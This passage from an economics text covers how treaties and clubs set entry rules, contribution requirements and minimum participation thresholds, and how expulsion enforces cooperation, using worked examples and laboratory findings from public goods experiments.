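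A treaty that too few countries want to join may still need to refuse some that do, because their entry can drive others out. In Harstad's treaty model, with *b* equal to 1, suppose a unit of emissions does harm of 1 to country A, 1 to B and 3 to C. If A and B cooperate, each gains 0.5, and C gains 6 from their cuts without doing anything. C would gain 22 by joining, because A and B would have to take account of the harm to C and cut four times as much. Each of them would then lose 2, so they would quit. No coalition therefore lasts under open membership, but A and B's agreement survives if they can keep C out.

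Finus found the same pattern in a climate model with twelve world regions. A region such as the European Union, where cuts are expensive and the benefits are large, would contribute little to a coalition and gain a lot. China could cut cheaply but would benefit little, so it would do most of the work. The results, without payments between regions, were as follows:

| Entry rule | Stable coalitions | Share of the possible gain achieved by the best one |
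|---|---|---|
| Open | None | 0% |
| Majority consent | 1 | 4% |
| Unanimous consent | 3 | 6% |

When several coalitions could form at once, unanimity allowed eight stable arrangements, the best of which achieved 12% of the possible gain. Eyckmans and Finus also found that exclusive membership improved outcomes in a more detailed climate model.

These are small improvements, and payments can achieve more than vetoes. When Finus kept membership open but had members share their gains in proportion to their emissions, the United States, China, Eastern Europe and the energy exporters formed a stable coalition that achieved 36% of the possible gain. Payments also work in the three-country example. If C joined and paid A and B 6 each, A and B would each have 4, as much as either could get by leaving, and C would have 10, more than the 6 it gets outside. A right to refuse entry is most useful when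 such payments are impossible.

### Admitting future voters

New members usually get a vote, including on whom to admit next. In *Dynamic Voting in Clubs*, Kevin Roberts considered people who join in a fixed order, where those later in the order prefer a larger club. Each admission then shifts the majority towards further growth.

Suppose three friends, A, B and C, run a supper club that decides by majority vote. A couple, D and E, want to join, and a second couple, F and G, want to join after them. The table shows how much the club is worth to each person at each size.

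| Members | A and B, each | C | D and E, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 7 | 6 | 13 | 13 |

All three friends would prefer a club of five to a club of three. But once D and E joined, they and C could outvote A and B and admit the second couple. A and B would then get 6, and they could not reverse the decision if the club cannot expel anyone. A and B therefore vote against D and E, and the club stays at three, although all five people would be better off in a club of five.

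A stricter admission rule would make this club larger. If admission required four-fifths of the votes, A and B could block the second couple, so they would have no reason to turn away the first. The club would also grow if D and E joined but could not vote on admissions, provided A and B kept their majority among the original three.

In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012) studied such problems more generally. They showed that groups may resist beneficial changes because of the further changes that would follow, and that an arrangement can be stable because the alternatives people prefer are unstable. Suppose a club of seven would admit a third couple, with D, E, F and G in favour, but C prefers a club of five to a club of nine. C would then vote with A and B against admitting the second couple. The club would stop at five, so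 A and B could safely admit D and E at the start. Farsighted countries reason the same way when they stay in a treaty of five because a treaty of four would collapse.

This works only if people predict future votes correctly. A club that misjudges what its new members want may grow much larger than its founders intended, or refuse people who would have caused no trouble.

### Recognising the wrong rule

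Open entry works best when newcomers barely reduce what existing members get, or when a group gains from keeping its rivals weak. It works badly if people keep joining until membership is hardly worth having. In the group of ten, each person gets 20, whereas each member of a group of six would have got 36. Letting members start a second group may solve this without closing the first, as it did for the twelve people.

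Members should control entry when crowding is severe or when some applicants would make the agreement unacceptable to existing members. Their control is too tight if they turn away people who would gain far more than the members would lose. Suppose a thirteenth person arrives when there are two groups of six. Joining either group would be worth 24 to the newcomer and would cost its members a total of 6. The newcomer could pay each member 2 and everyone would gain, so a group that refuses such an offer has probably set its rules badly, unless its members fear how the newcomer would vote. Exclusion can also do harm when no such offer is made. In the ten-firm industry, the last firm could not afford to buy its way in, and customers paid higher prices as a result.

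Unanimous consent protects members whom a newcomer would drive out, but it lets one person block an applicant whom everyone else wants. Majority consent avoids that, but its typical problem is that members vote against applicants they like because they fear how those applicants would vote on later admissions, as in the supper club example. Limiting newcomers' votes or requiring a larger majority for later admissions addresses this fear directly.

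Restrictions on leaving are hardest to justify when people have not yet found the right groups. They can protect a good arrangement, such as the two groups of five, from a move that benefits one person but leads to further moves that make things worse. But if members of several small groups all want to leave and cannot, as in the three groups of four, the restriction keeps them from a better arrangement.

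## Setting how much members must do and how many must join

The households that hire a snowplough might agree that each member pays $100 a winter, and that nobody owes anything until 20 households have signed. The $100 is the required contribution, the least a member must contribute to belong. The 20-household clause is a minimum participation rule, under which members' obligations begin only when a stated number have joined. A lower required contribution makes membership cheaper, while a minimum participation rule makes staying out riskier, because one missing household can mean that nobody pays and the road isn't cleared.

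### Asking less of each member

The limit of three countries per treaty assumes that members take full account of the harm they do to one another. In *Modesty may pay!*, Finus and Maus (2008) considered treaties with more modest targets, in which members take account of only a fraction γ of the benefit they give one another. The treaty is as demanding as before when γ is 1, and members do little more than they would alone when γ is close to 0.

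Harstad works out the effect using the payoffs behind the three-member limit. As before, an extra cut of *x* units costs a country *bx*²/2 and gives every other country *cx*. In a coalition of *M*, each member now cuts until the cost of one more unit, *bx*, equals γ times its value to the other members, (*M* − 1)*c*. That gives

*x* = γ(*M* − 1)*c*/*b*.

A member that leaves saves the cost of these cuts. In units of *c*²/*b*, the saving is

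γ²(*M* − 1)²/2.

The other *M* − 1 members then stop counting the harm to the leaver, so each of them cuts γ*c*/*b* less. In the same units, the leaver loses

γ(*M* − 1).

Staying is at least as good when the loss is no smaller than the saving, which means that

*M* ≤ 1 + 2/γ.

Halving γ halves what a member would lose by leaving but cuts what it would save to a quarter. With five members and γ at 1, a member would save 8 and lose 4 by leaving, so it leaves. With γ at 0.5, it would save 2 and lose 2, so it has no reason to leave.

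| γ | Largest stable size | Total extra cuts, in units of *c*/*b* | Total if the same members cooperated fully | Gain of each member, in units of *c*²/*b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 6 |
| 0.2 | 11 | 22 | 110 | 18 |

Each member makes extra cuts of 2 units in every row. A lower γ reduces the weight that a member puts on each of the others, but there are more of them, and at the largest stable size the two effects cancel. Members of the lenient treaty therefore cut as much as members of the demanding one. Their cuts are modest only compared with the 10 units that each of eleven countries could cut.

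If there are eleven countries, the three treaties achieve 10%, 16% and 36% of the possible gain. With a hundred countries, a treaty lenient enough to include them all achieves only 4%, though that is over thirty times as much as three fully cooperating countries would achieve.

Slightly relaxing an existing demanding treaty may attract no new members. A country outside a fully cooperating trio gets 6 from the trio's cuts. It would also get 6 as one of five members with γ at 0.5, so it gains nothing by joining. Joining is worth more (8) only once γ is lowered to 0.4, where the treaty can hold six members. *Modesty Pays* (Finus 2004), an earlier version of the argument, shows that outsiders will join a relaxed treaty only if total emissions fall as a result, and that every country then gains. Without an existing treaty, this safeguard is missing, and countries might settle on a lenient treaty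 that is worse than a demanding one.

### When modesty stops paying

Relaxing the requirement helps only while there are more countries to bring in. If only eleven countries matter, lowering γ from 0.2 to 0.1 adds no members and halves everyone's cuts. Even when more countries could join, a small reduction in γ can shrink each member's cuts without adding members. At a γ of 0.45, the treaty still has five members, but each cuts by 1.8 units instead of 2.

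Some countries may also be willing to join on any terms. Harstad gives the example of European Union members, which cannot easily stay out of a treaty that the rest of the Union has joined. Suppose there are six such countries, and each gains 12.5 if they cooperate fully. If only two other countries matter, the best treaty that includes all eight gives each member 12, so the six do better on their own. If five others matter, a treaty of all eleven gives each member 18, so the six would prefer it. The other five would rather stay out, because they would then get 30 each from the six countries' efforts. The six would also make larger total cuts on their own than all eleven would together (30 units against 22). A lenient treaty can therefore be better for the countries that would join on any terms and still do less about the problem.

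Harstad uses this comparison to explain why governments moved from the demanding Kyoto Protocol to the lenient Paris Agreement. By the 2010s, more emerging economies had become important enough to be worth attracting, and some of Kyoto's members were no longer willing to stay in that type of treaty. Under the Paris Agreement, a country writes its own plan and may offer a little more than it would have done anyway, to reduce the risk that others reject the deal. The result resembles a γ between 0 and 1. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because there are only two global climate treaties to compare it with.

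A treaty can also avoid the choice between breadth and depth by requiring different amounts from different members. Suppose *b* and *c* are both 1, five keen countries are willing to cut by 4 units each, and ten reluctant ones by only 1. A treaty among the keen countries gives each of them 8. A treaty requiring 1 unit from all fifteen countries gives each 13.5. If the keen countries cut by 4 and the others by 1, each keen country gets 18 and each reluctant one 28.5. Both groups do better than under either of the other two treaties. Climate negotiators call this "common but differentiated responsibilities".

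### Whether members would keep modest promises

Spycher and Winkler (2020), in *Strategic Delegation in the Formation of Modest International Environmental Agreements*, object that doing what Finus and Maus assume is not in a member's interest. Bargaining might lead countries to maximise their joint gain, which would justify a γ of 1, but it is unclear why they would agree to maximise anything else. Spycher and Winkler answer this objection with a market in emission permits that refunds its revenue to members. Each country in this market pursues only its own interest, and the cuts match those of a modest treaty.

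They then show that voters in a country that is already a member can undo a treaty's modest requirements by electing a government that cares more about the environment than they do. If members count half of each other's harm, a government that values its country's harm at twice what its voters do gets the full amount counted. Voters in every member country reason this way, so the treaty becomes as demanding as before and can hold no more members. The result reverses if the elected governments also decide whether to join. All of them then find the treaty modest enough to join, and it delivers what the voters regard as full cooperation. The effect of a lenient requirement can therefore depend on a detail of domestic politics that the simpler model leaves out.

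Modest promises are easier to keep in that members need not value the future as highly. Suppose the same members meet repeatedly and all cooperation ends as soon as anyone cheats. A member who cheats avoids the cost of this period's cuts but loses the gains from cooperation in every later period. If members value the next period at a fraction δ of the present one, Harstad finds that they comply when γ ≤ 2δ. Full cooperation (γ = 1) therefore needs a δ of at least 0.5, but a γ of 0.2 needs only 0.1. Groups that can expel members may not have to end all cooperation to punish one who cheats.

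### Evidence on lower requirements

Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, ran the first laboratory test of the theory, with 500 students in groups of ten. As in the treaty model, contributing became steadily more expensive the more a student gave, and the group did best if everyone contributed 50 tokens. Each student first decided whether to join a coalition. In some groups, members then had to contribute the amount that was best for the coalition. In others, their required contribution was based on only half the benefit to members. Because this included only half of a member's own benefit as well, the theory predicted six members rather than five.

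| How the coalition set contributions | Average number of members | Average contribution per person |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | 12.3 |
| Full account of members' benefit | 3.50 | 12.1 |
| Half of members' benefit | 3.22 | 8.5 |
| Lowest minimum that any member proposed | 5.07 | 14.8 |

Halving the requirement attracted no additional members and reduced contributions by almost a third. More people joined when members could see how many had joined before proposing a minimum, with the lowest proposal binding them all. The larger these coalitions were, the further their minimum fell below the best contribution for a coalition of that size. The fraction of that contribution they settled on was close to the one that would, in theory, hold such a coalition together. The trade-off between size and ambition therefore appeared only when members set the terms themselves. A requirement that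 adapts to the turnout may also feel safer to people who fear being one of the few contributors. When all ten people had to take part in setting the minimum, contributions rose to 22.1, which suggests that letting people opt out was a bigger obstacle than the size of the requirement.

Later theory is more favourable to modest treaties. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) models countries that build up a public good over time and can join or leave an agreement at any moment. Members give one another's welfare less weight than their own. When the time horizon is finite, an agreement gains members over time and then ends. Lenient agreements are larger than demanding ones and produce more welfare, even though they end sooner. Colombo and colleagues assume that each extra unit of contribution costs the same,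 whereas Finus and Maus assume that it costs more, so the advantage of lenient agreements does not depend on rising costs. Both models assume that more people join when the requirement is lower, which did not happen in the laboratory.

### Making each signature decisive

A minimum participation rule can enlarge a group without reducing what each member does. In the public goods game with 16 people, 10 units each and a marginal return of 0.2, suppose people who sign an agreement must contribute all their units, but only if enough people sign.

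| Signatures needed | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Each person gets if one signatory withdraws | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 | 22 | 10 | 132 |
| 16 | 32 | – | 10 | 352 |

A threshold of six produces the same six-member coalition that formed when members contributed only if contributing made them better off as a group. None of the six withdraws, because the agreement would then lapse, and nobody else gains by signing.

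With a threshold of 16, the agreement fails if anyone withdraws, so a person who withdraws loses 22 units and cannot benefit from the agreement as an outsider. Signing is also risk-free, because a person who signs owes nothing unless everyone else signs too. Under the lower threshold, someone who signs without knowing what the others will do may turn out to be the seventh signatory, and would then have been 8 units better off not signing. Neither rule guarantees success. If nobody else signs, one signature makes no difference, so an agreement that nobody signs is also stable.

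People who care only about their own earnings should choose the higher threshold if they can vote on it in advance. McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund (2011), in *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, assume that voters do not yet know who will join the coalition and that each expects the same chance of joining as everyone else. In the example, a threshold of six gives each person a 6 in 16 chance of joining and earning 12, and a 10 in 16 chance of staying out and earning 22, for an average of 18.25. With a threshold of 16, each person earns 32 for certain.

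Almost all international environmental treaties have a rule of this kind, according to McEvoy and colleagues. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the consumption of ozone-depleting substances. The Kyoto Protocol needed 55 parties with 55% of 1990 greenhouse gas emissions. The convention protecting the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic needed all 13 of its parties. Counting emissions as well as signatures makes it more likely that meeting the threshold depends on large polluters.

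### Whether the others would walk away

A threshold works only if people believe it will be enforced. Suppose 15 of the 16 people have signed and the last one refuses. Under the rule, the agreement lapses and everyone gets 10. But the 15 could ignore the rule, contribute anyway and get 30 each. If the last person expects them to do that, they expect to get 40 by refusing and only 32 by signing. Everyone would prefer to be the one who refuses, so the rule no longer gets everyone to sign.

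The threshold of six does not have this weakness. If one of the six refuses, the other five would only break even by contributing, so they have nothing to gain by going ahead. The most believable threshold is therefore the size of the smallest group that gains, but it also achieves the least. A higher threshold is believable only if something stops the willing countries from going ahead with fewer members, such as a treaty text that would take years to renegotiate.

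Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, raise the same doubt about people who care only about money, but point out that a sense of fairness could make the refusal credible. They tested this with groups of four. In each of 20 rounds, each person received 20 points and said whether they were willing to join an organisation that would commit its members to contributing everything. Those who were willing then learned how many others were, and the organisation went ahead only if they all voted for it. It cost 2 points in total to run. People outside it could contribute whatever they liked.

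When the marginal return was 0.4, three members were enough to gain. Each would get about 23 points, against 20 if nobody contributed, while the person outside would get 44. When the marginal return was 0.65, two members were enough. About three-quarters of the organisations that formed included all four people, although the smallest profitable ones should have formed if people cared only about money. Groups often turned down smaller organisations that would have been profitable, so organisations formed in only 43% of rounds with the lower return and 61% with the higher one. They became more common with practice, and by the final rounds between 70% and 100% of groups had one.

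### Refusing to be worse off than a free rider

Kosfeld and colleagues explain these refusals with a model of inequality aversion that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. People in the model dislike earning less than others, and to a lesser extent dislike earning more. Leaving out the second part, a person's satisfaction is

own earnings − α × (total shortfall)/(*n* − 1),

where the total shortfall adds up how far the person is behind each of those who earn more, *n* is the number of people in the game, and α measures how much the person minds. Someone with an α of 0 cares only about money.

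In the 16-person example, a coalition of six gives each member 2 units more than no coalition would. But each member earns 10 units less than each of the ten outsiders, which lowers the member's utility by 100α/15, or about 6.7α. Anyone with an α above 0.3 would therefore rather have no coalition. Larger coalitions give members more and leave fewer outsiders, so a person who minds being behind more needs a larger one. The smallest acceptable coalition has eight members for someone with an α of 1, ten for an α of 2 and twelve for an α of 4.

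The same dislike can make a demand for full participation believable. In the groups of four with the lower return, an α of about 0.5 is enough to make someone reject an organisation of three. In the 16-person example, however, α would have to be above 30 to make anyone refuse, because 15 signatories would each gain 20 units by going ahead without the last person, and one free rider adds little to the average shortfall. Fairness therefore supports full participation most strongly in small groups where a partial agreement is barely worth having. People may resent one conspicuous free rider more than this averaging formula implies, in which case the model understates how often they would refuse.

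### When people block a coalition that would pay

McEvoy and colleagues had groups of six vote in every round on how many members a coalition would need, and the most popular number became the rule. Each person had 10 units and could contribute all of them or nothing. People then decided in turn whether to join, and could see what the others had decided so far. Each contribution was worth an average of 4.5 units to everyone, but in half of the groups only the first three contributions had any value. In those groups, the efficient coalition had three members, and the other three people were free riders.

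| | All six contributions useful | Only three useful |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for a threshold of three | 5% | 43% |
| Votes for a threshold of six | 61% | 27% |
| Rounds in which any coalition formed | 85% | 48% |
| Rounds in which the efficient coalition formed | 68% | 23% |
| Earnings as a share of the maximum | 88% | 69% |

Groups that set the threshold at all six members reached it 95% of the time, although one refusal would have prevented the coalition from forming.

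Even when only three contributions were useful, many people wanted all six to contribute. Members got 13.5 units whether the coalition had three members or six. In the coalition of six, three more people each gave up 10 units they would otherwise have kept, and those 30 units added no benefit. This coalition formed in 18% of rounds, nearly as often as the efficient coalition of three.

Groups that chose a threshold of three reached it less than half the time. Of the 31 failures, 18 happened because someone who had voted for that threshold refused to join when their decision was critical. Voting for the threshold and then refusing to join makes sense for a person who would be glad to see three others contribute but would rather have no coalition than be one of the three. This pattern fits inequality aversion well. However, the evidence comes from only twelve groups, and people who played 20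 rounds together may also have refused in order to get a better deal later.

In *Inequality Aversion and Coalition Formation*, McEvoy and Stranlund (2016) avoided that problem by reshuffling groups of ten every round. They fixed the threshold and varied how much more a free rider earned than a member. The table shows how often coalitions formed. Amounts are in experimental dollars, each worth ten US cents.

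| | Free riders earn $7 more | Free riders earn $15 more |
|---|---|---|
| Three members needed | 96% | 75% |
| Six members needed | 87% | 62% |

Members of a coalition that just met its threshold always earned $2 or $3 more than they would have with no coalition, so people who cared only about money should have formed one every time. The larger gap reduced success by 21 percentage points at one threshold and 25 at the other. Students at one university played the top-left and bottom-right versions, and students at another played the other two. A difference between the universities cannot explain both drops, because it would have lowered success at one threshold and raised it at the other.

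McEvoy and Stranlund found that success was lower with a threshold of six members than with three at both gaps, although most of the differences were too small to rule out chance. They had expected the higher threshold to help, because it leaves fewer free riders to resent. Success may have been lower because it is harder to get six people to agree.

The order in which people decided also mattered. McEvoy's *Not It* analyses the versions in the top-left and bottom-right cells. With ten people and a threshold of six, the coalition can still form if four people refuse, but it then needs all six of the others, so anyone who wants to free ride should refuse early. Most of the first four people to decide did refuse, and 88% of the successful coalitions had exactly six members. When only three members were needed and free riding paid less, most of the early deciders joined. Successful coalitions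 then had more than four members on average, although the extra members would have earned more by staying out. The minimum size can therefore also become the maximum, especially when members give up a lot.

### Choosing the threshold

Requiring everyone to join removes free riders but leaves no room for mistakes. If each of the 16 people in the example intends to sign but has a 5% chance of failing to, the chance that all 16 sign is only 44%. Lowering the threshold to 14 raises the chance of success to 96%, but it also tempts people to be one of the two who can stay out, since an outsider would get 38 and a signatory 28. A slightly lower threshold is better than requiring everyone only when most failures to sign are accidental rather than deliberate.

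A fallback can provide some of both. *Minimum participation rules for the provision of public goods* (Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt, 2013) studies several rules, including one that first tries for unanimity and accepts partial participation if that fails. In the example, the fallback has to be small. If one person refuses and the other 15 go ahead, the refuser gets 40, compared with 32 from signing. If the group instead starts again with a threshold of six, the refuser gets at most 22. Any fallback of up to ten members keeps signing the better choice and still secures some of the benefit if the first attempt fails.

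The required contribution also affects how people react to outsiders. In Harstad's model with eleven countries, a country outside the treaty is 4 units better off than a member whether the treaty holds three countries or five. But members of the three-country treaty, which demands more of each member, gain only 2 and see eight countries doing better than they are, so anyone with an α above about 0.6 would rather have no treaty. Members of the five-country treaty gain 6 and would refuse only with an α above 2.5. A treaty of all eleven leaves no outsiders to resent. A lower requirement reduces resentment here only because it attracts more members. In the linear public goods game, for example, halving the contribution while keeping the threshold at six halves both a member's gain and the free riders' advantage, so the same people would still refuse.

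## Using expulsion to enforce contributions

When law partners expel a weak colleague, they stop sharing their income with that person, so expelling them can leave the others better off. But in a group that produces an uncrowded public good, a free rider takes nothing away from the others, and even a weak contributor adds something. The remaining members therefore lose by expelling anyone who contributes at all, unless the expulsion changes how other people behave.

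### Why the threat may be empty

In the public goods game with 16 people, 10 units each and a marginal return of 0.2, expelling someone who contributes 3 units each period reduces each remaining member's earnings by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 units a period. A remaining member gains overall only if the other fourteen respond by contributing more than 3 extra units between them, or about 0.2 each. In general, expelling someone who contributes *c* benefits a remaining member only if it raises the others' contributions by more than *c* in total. If nobody would respond, the exclusion threshold is zero.

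A known final period weakens the threat of expulsion even further if players must pay a small fee when they vote for an expulsion that succeeds. Selfish players contribute nothing in the last period, so they would not pay to expel someone just before it. Without that threat, they contribute nothing in the second-to-last period either, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period, as it does in the game without expulsion.

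Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, illustrate the problem with a parable about a tribe of hunters. A man called Uurguu skips the hunt, then argues that the tribe should forgive him because everyone will have more meat if he hunts tomorrow than if they drive him out. The tribe expels him immediately.

### How expulsion can be rational

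Hirshleifer and Rasmusen showed that purely selfish people could behave like this tribe. In each round of their game, members vote on whom to expel and then decide whether to cooperate. Voting is free, and one vote is enough to expel someone for a round. Cooperation produces more per person in a larger group, but group size makes no difference if nobody cooperates. Being outside the group is worse than being in one where nobody cooperates.

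The players follow a strategy called Banishment. They cooperate in every round but the last, and they vote to expel anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. Failing to vote against a cheat also breaks the rules, and so does voting against someone innocent.

The argument that this strategy is stable starts from the end of the game:

- In the last round, nobody cooperates, so the others will not miss an expelled player. They lose nothing by expelling someone who cheated in the round before.
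- This makes the threat believable in the next-to-last round. A cheat saves the cost of cooperating but then spends a round outside. Cheating does not pay if being outside costs more than cooperating and players care enough about the next round.
- In earlier rounds, the group does lose something by expelling a cheat who would have cooperated again. But the whole group shares that loss, while a member who refuses to vote against the cheat is the next to go.

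Enforcement by expulsion is fragile because members are indifferent in the final vote about whether to expel anyone. If voting had any downside for them, they would not vote, and cooperation would break down. If they gained by expelling people, for example by seizing their property, they would expel innocent members too. Even when voting has no downside, there is another equilibrium in which nobody cooperates and nobody expels anyone.

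Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's solution is "a little morality", a slight satisfaction from expelling someone who broke the rules. This makes cooperation the only equilibrium and can also outweigh a small voting cost. A conscience that made people cooperate unconditionally would need to be stronger, because it would have to outweigh the whole gain from cheating.

The threat of expulsion can also enforce a harmful custom. In one example, six people play two rounds. Each gets 100 in a round if they all ignore the custom, but only 25 if they all follow it. Someone who breaks the custom alone in the first round gets 40, but is then expelled and loses 150 in the second. Everyone therefore follows the custom in the first round, and each earns 125 in total instead of 200. Traders might likewise refuse to hire Black workers because they fear that other traders would shun them for it.

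### Punishing one member or everyone

Members can also punish a cheat by ending all cooperation, as in the repeated version of Harstad's treaty model. In a treaty of *M* members, complying with a cut of *x* is worth *c*(*M* − 1)*x* − *bx*²/2 in every period, the benefit of the others' cuts less the cost of one's own. A cheat gets *c*(*M* − 1)*x* once and nothing afterwards. If there is no known last period and members value each period at a fraction δ of the one before, they comply when

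[*c*(*M* − 1)*x* − *bx*²/2]/(1 − δ) ≥ *c*(*M* − 1)*x*,

which simplifies to

*x* ≤ 2δ*c*(*M* − 1)/*b*.

With five members, *b* and *c* equal to 1, and a δ of 0.3, each member can be relied on to cut 2.4 units. With nine members, this rises to 4.8 because a cheat has more to lose. A larger treaty makes members more willing to comply but countries less willing to join. This is because a country that leaves a large treaty expects the others to cut slightly less, whereas a cheat expects them to stop cutting altogether.

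Under Harstad's extended condition, a temporary collapse can deter cheating even if members don't notice every offence. With five fully cooperating members and a δ of 0.8, a pause of two periods is enough if members always notice cheating, and four periods if they notice it half the time. If they notice it less than a quarter of the time, even a permanent collapse would not deter it.

The public goods game shows why a group might prefer expelling a cheat to ending cooperation. Suppose the 16 people play indefinitely and all contribute everything, so that each gets 32 units a period. Someone who cheats gets 40 units in that period. If cooperation then ended for good, everyone would get 10 units a period, and a selfish person would gain nothing by cheating if δ was at least 0.27. If the group instead expelled the cheat, who then got 5 units a period, the minimum δ would be 0.23. The two threats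 deter selfish people about equally well, but each innocent member would lose 22 units a period if cooperation ended and only 2 if the cheat was expelled.

Ending cooperation still has two advantages over expulsion. Members do not need to know who cheated, and the penalty works even when they cannot cut the cheat off from the benefits. For example, a country expelled from a climate treaty would still benefit from the remaining members' emissions cuts.

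### Voting people out in the laboratory

Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, tested whether people would expel others at a cost to themselves. They used the same 16-person game and told everyone that it would last 15 periods. After every period except the last, players saw what everyone had contributed and could vote to expel anyone.

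A player who received votes from at least half of the current members moved permanently to a second group, whose members got only 5 units a period and could not vote. Everyone who voted for a successful expulsion paid 0.25 units, or about one US cent. The experiment had eight sessions and 128 students. In four sessions, students played 15 periods without expulsion and then 15 with it. In the other four, they played two games with expulsion.

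| Game | Contributions in period 1 | Contributions later | Average number expelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No expulsion | 67% | 31% in period 3, 8% in period 15 | – |
| Expulsion, after a game without it | 83% | 98% in period 12 | 4.5 |
| Expulsion, first game | 87% | 90–94% up to period 14 | 2.25 |
| Expulsion, second game | 95% | 100% in periods 10 to 13 | 1.25 |

For the games with expulsion, the table includes only contributions from people still in the original group. Expelled players typically earned about 20 units a period less than members. Their group never reached the six people needed to gain by cooperating, and most of them soon contributed nothing. Even so, average earnings, including those of expelled players, were higher in each of the twelve games with expulsion than in any of the four without it.

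In a longer working paper, Cinyabuguma and colleagues estimated how much the remaining members lost from each expulsion. The average expelled player had contributed 2.82 units in their last period in the group and had about seven periods left to play. If their contributions had kept falling by 0.20 units a period, they would have contributed another 14.14 units. Each remaining member would have received 0.2 units for every unit contributed, so each lost 2.83 units, about eleven times the voting fee.

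Higher contributions from the remaining members could easily make up for this loss. Cinyabuguma and colleagues estimated that an expulsion raised the average contribution of those who remained by 0.86 units in the next period. With fifteen people left, each member gains about 2.4 units in a single period from the other fourteen contributing more. If the increase lasts, members recover their loss within two periods.

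### How the tolerated minimum rose

The experimenters set no required contribution, but players were more likely to vote to expel someone the further their contribution fell below the group's average. Contributing 8 units was therefore fairly safe when the average was 8 or 8.5, and riskier when it was 9.5.

The first vote usually removed one or more of the lowest contributors. A few of the highest contributors then gave slightly less, because they had seen that members who gave less could stay. But most members gave more, especially those who had received some votes. As the average rose, a contribution that had been acceptable became one of the lowest, and the member making it had to give more or risk expulsion. The contribution needed to stay in the group kept rising in this way until almost everyone contributed everything.

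Votes that fell short of the half needed for expulsion served as warnings. The working paper estimates that, in games where players had not faced expulsion before, each extra vote led the recipient to contribute 3–4% more in the next period. Players voted against nobody on 73% of occasions. Groups lost the fewest members in the games where the threat of expulsion worked best, so high cooperation did not require a small group.

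Selfish players who knew that everyone else was selfish would not have expelled anyone. The results are easier to explain if some people enjoy punishing free riders, or if enough people believe that others do. Surprisingly, players who contributed less tended to cast more votes against low contributors. Cinyabuguma and colleagues suggest that reluctant contributors resented others for avoiding a burden they themselves had to bear.

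### What happened when the threat ended

Contributions collapsed in the fifteenth period, after the last vote. They also fell slightly in the fourteenth in two of the three versions. A selfish player had good reason to stop contributing in the fourteenth, because this saved 8 units, while being expelled with one period left cost only 5 if nobody else would contribute in the last period.

Groups in other experiments reached similar levels of cooperation by talking beforehand or by choosing their partners, and their contributions fell much less in the last period. Cinyabuguma and colleagues infer that relying on threats prevented people from learning to trust each other. However, this inference depends on comparing separate experiments with different rules. The last-period collapse in the expulsion experiment is enough to show that fear of expulsion had kept contributions high, but not that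 trust would have developed without it.

The threat of expulsion is less effective when it ends early. In *Cooperation limitations under a one-time threat of expulsion and punishment*, players could vote people out only once, after the fifth of 15 rounds. Groups achieved 58% efficiency. In a second version, players could also vote to punish the remaining members after the tenth round. They contributed more before that vote, but efficiency was about the same, at 57%, after subtracting the cost of voting and punishing. The prospect of later punishment also raised the standard for staying in the group, and players expelled people who had contributed more than those expelled in the first version.

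### Expulsion from small groups

Losing one of 16 people lowers the most a member can earn from 32 units to 30. Maier-Rigaud, Martinsson and Staffiero (2005), in *Ostracism and the Provision of a Public Good*, studied groups of six with a marginal return of 0.6, where losing one person lowers that maximum from 36 to 30. Their 96 participants played ten periods with expulsion and ten without, in either order. Three votes were enough to expel someone from a group of five or six. Expelled players kept their 10 units a period but received nothing from the public good.

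People used expulsion despite the higher cost. The groups expelled 33 of the 96 participants, about twice the rate in Cinyabuguma and colleagues' experiment, and nearly half of these expulsions happened in the first two periods. After the first few periods, those who remained contributed more than 80% of their units, while contributions fell sharply when expulsion was not possible.

The average contribution was still about 70% even with expelled players counted as contributing nothing. Maier-Rigaud and colleagues conclude that expulsion raised earnings even after accounting for the smaller groups, but the statistical evidence for this was weaker than the evidence that the remaining players contributed more.

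### Whether groups choose to allow expulsion

People may not want a rule that could be used against them. In *Voting on the threat of exclusion in a public goods experiment*, Dannenberg, Haita-Falah and Zitzelsberger (2019) let groups of five decide by majority vote whether to allow expulsion. The marginal return was 0.4. Groups voted at the start of each of four five-round phases, and anyone expelled stayed out until the phase ended. Adopting the rule was free for some groups, but for others it cut everyone's endowment from 10 units to 8.

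| | Free rule | Costly rule |
|---|---|---|
| Groups adopting it in the first phase | 30% | 4% |
| Groups adopting it in the last phase | 96% | 52% |
| Average contribution without the rule | 41% | 41% |
| Average contribution with the rule | 76% | 74% |
| Average earnings per round without the rule | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| Average earnings per round with the rule | 15.7 | 12.4 |

People came to want the rule, and those who had earned little without it were the most likely to vote for it. But the costly rule left people worse off on average, even though it raised contributions about as much as the free rule did. If all five members had stayed, contributing 74% of an endowment of 8 would have given each 13.9 units, almost as much as they earned without the rule. Groups with the rule averaged only 4.3 members, however, and having fewer contributors made the fixed cost harder to recover.

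Cooperative people might be more likely to choose expulsion, which would exaggerate its apparent effect. Dannenberg and colleagues therefore assigned the same sequences of rules to other groups, which did not vote. Those groups contributed only slightly less, and the difference was not statistically significant. Removing low contributors does not explain the whole effect either, because the remaining players also contributed more than comparable players in groups without an expulsion rule.

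Dannenberg and colleagues offer an explanation in which expulsion can increase contributions even if the threat of it deters no one. Some people are so averse to inequality that they contribute only if everyone else does, so one selfish member is enough to stop them. If they expel that member, who contributes nothing anyway, they lose nothing and can start cooperating.

This explanation solves the credibility problem, but it does not fit the last round of each phase, when contributions fell to about the level in groups without the rule. If the remaining members had all been willing to cooperate with one another, and had known it, they would have kept contributing. Some members were probably still selfish, and others could not be sure which ones.

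### Letting people back in

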